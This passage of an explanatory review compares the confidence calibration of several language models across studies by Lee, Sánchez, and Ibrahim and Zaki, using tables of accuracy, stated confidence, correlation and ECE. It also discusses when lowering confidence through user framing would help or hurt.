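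*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The models had to match them to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and state their confidence in each match. A random guess is right a third of the time. The last column gives the correlation between confidence and correctness, which is positive if a model is more confident when it is right. This column combines results from this version of the task and three others that changed the introduction.

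| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

Cutting confidence by 20 points would help the last three models, which were near chance, but would widen Claude Fable 5's gap between confidence and accuracy from 27 points to 47. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on average, yet its confidence did not predict which matches were right. For Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, sending a reviewer the low-confidence answers would have been worse than sending randomly chosen ones.

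The study used only three texts, which Lee chose because the youngest writer sounded the oldest. The accuracy figures don't apply to other kinds of writing, and the correlations treat related answers as independent. Even so, one correction clearly had opposite effects on different models. Claude Opus 4.6 was also underconfident in all four categories of question that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested.

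The same model can need a different correction on another task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 41 finance questions three times each, using either the relevant documents alone or a full folder. Averages calculated from the published confidence groups show Claude Fable 5 slightly overconfident with the relevant documents (91.8% confidence, 89.4% accuracy) and more so with the full folder (88.2% and 80.5%). GPT-5.6 Sol, which was very close to calibrated in Lee's test, had 98.5% confidence and 82.9% accuracy with the relevant documents, with at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Grading errors may explain part of these gaps, since a later audit found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers for their wording.

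Ibrahim and Zaki provide the widest comparison of recent models, with stated percentages on 15 text-labelling tasks. Each figure in the table is a median over the tasks.

| Model | ECE | Answers with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 25.9% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19.2% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 9.5% | 94.2% |
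| GLM 5.3 | 0.168 | 37.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74.2% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86.2% | 63.7% |

The comparison isn't quite even because the OpenAI and Gemini models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have made their calibration somewhat worse. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort and 0.117 at the standard setting.

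None of these tests used user framing, so they show only how much overconfidence each model has to correct. A reduction in confidence large enough to correct GPT-5.6 Luna would leave Claude Opus 5 badly underconfident. Anyone considering user framing should first compare the model's average confidence with its accuracy under the ordinary prompt. If confidence is already at or below accuracy, the only good reason to switch to user framing is a higher AUROC.
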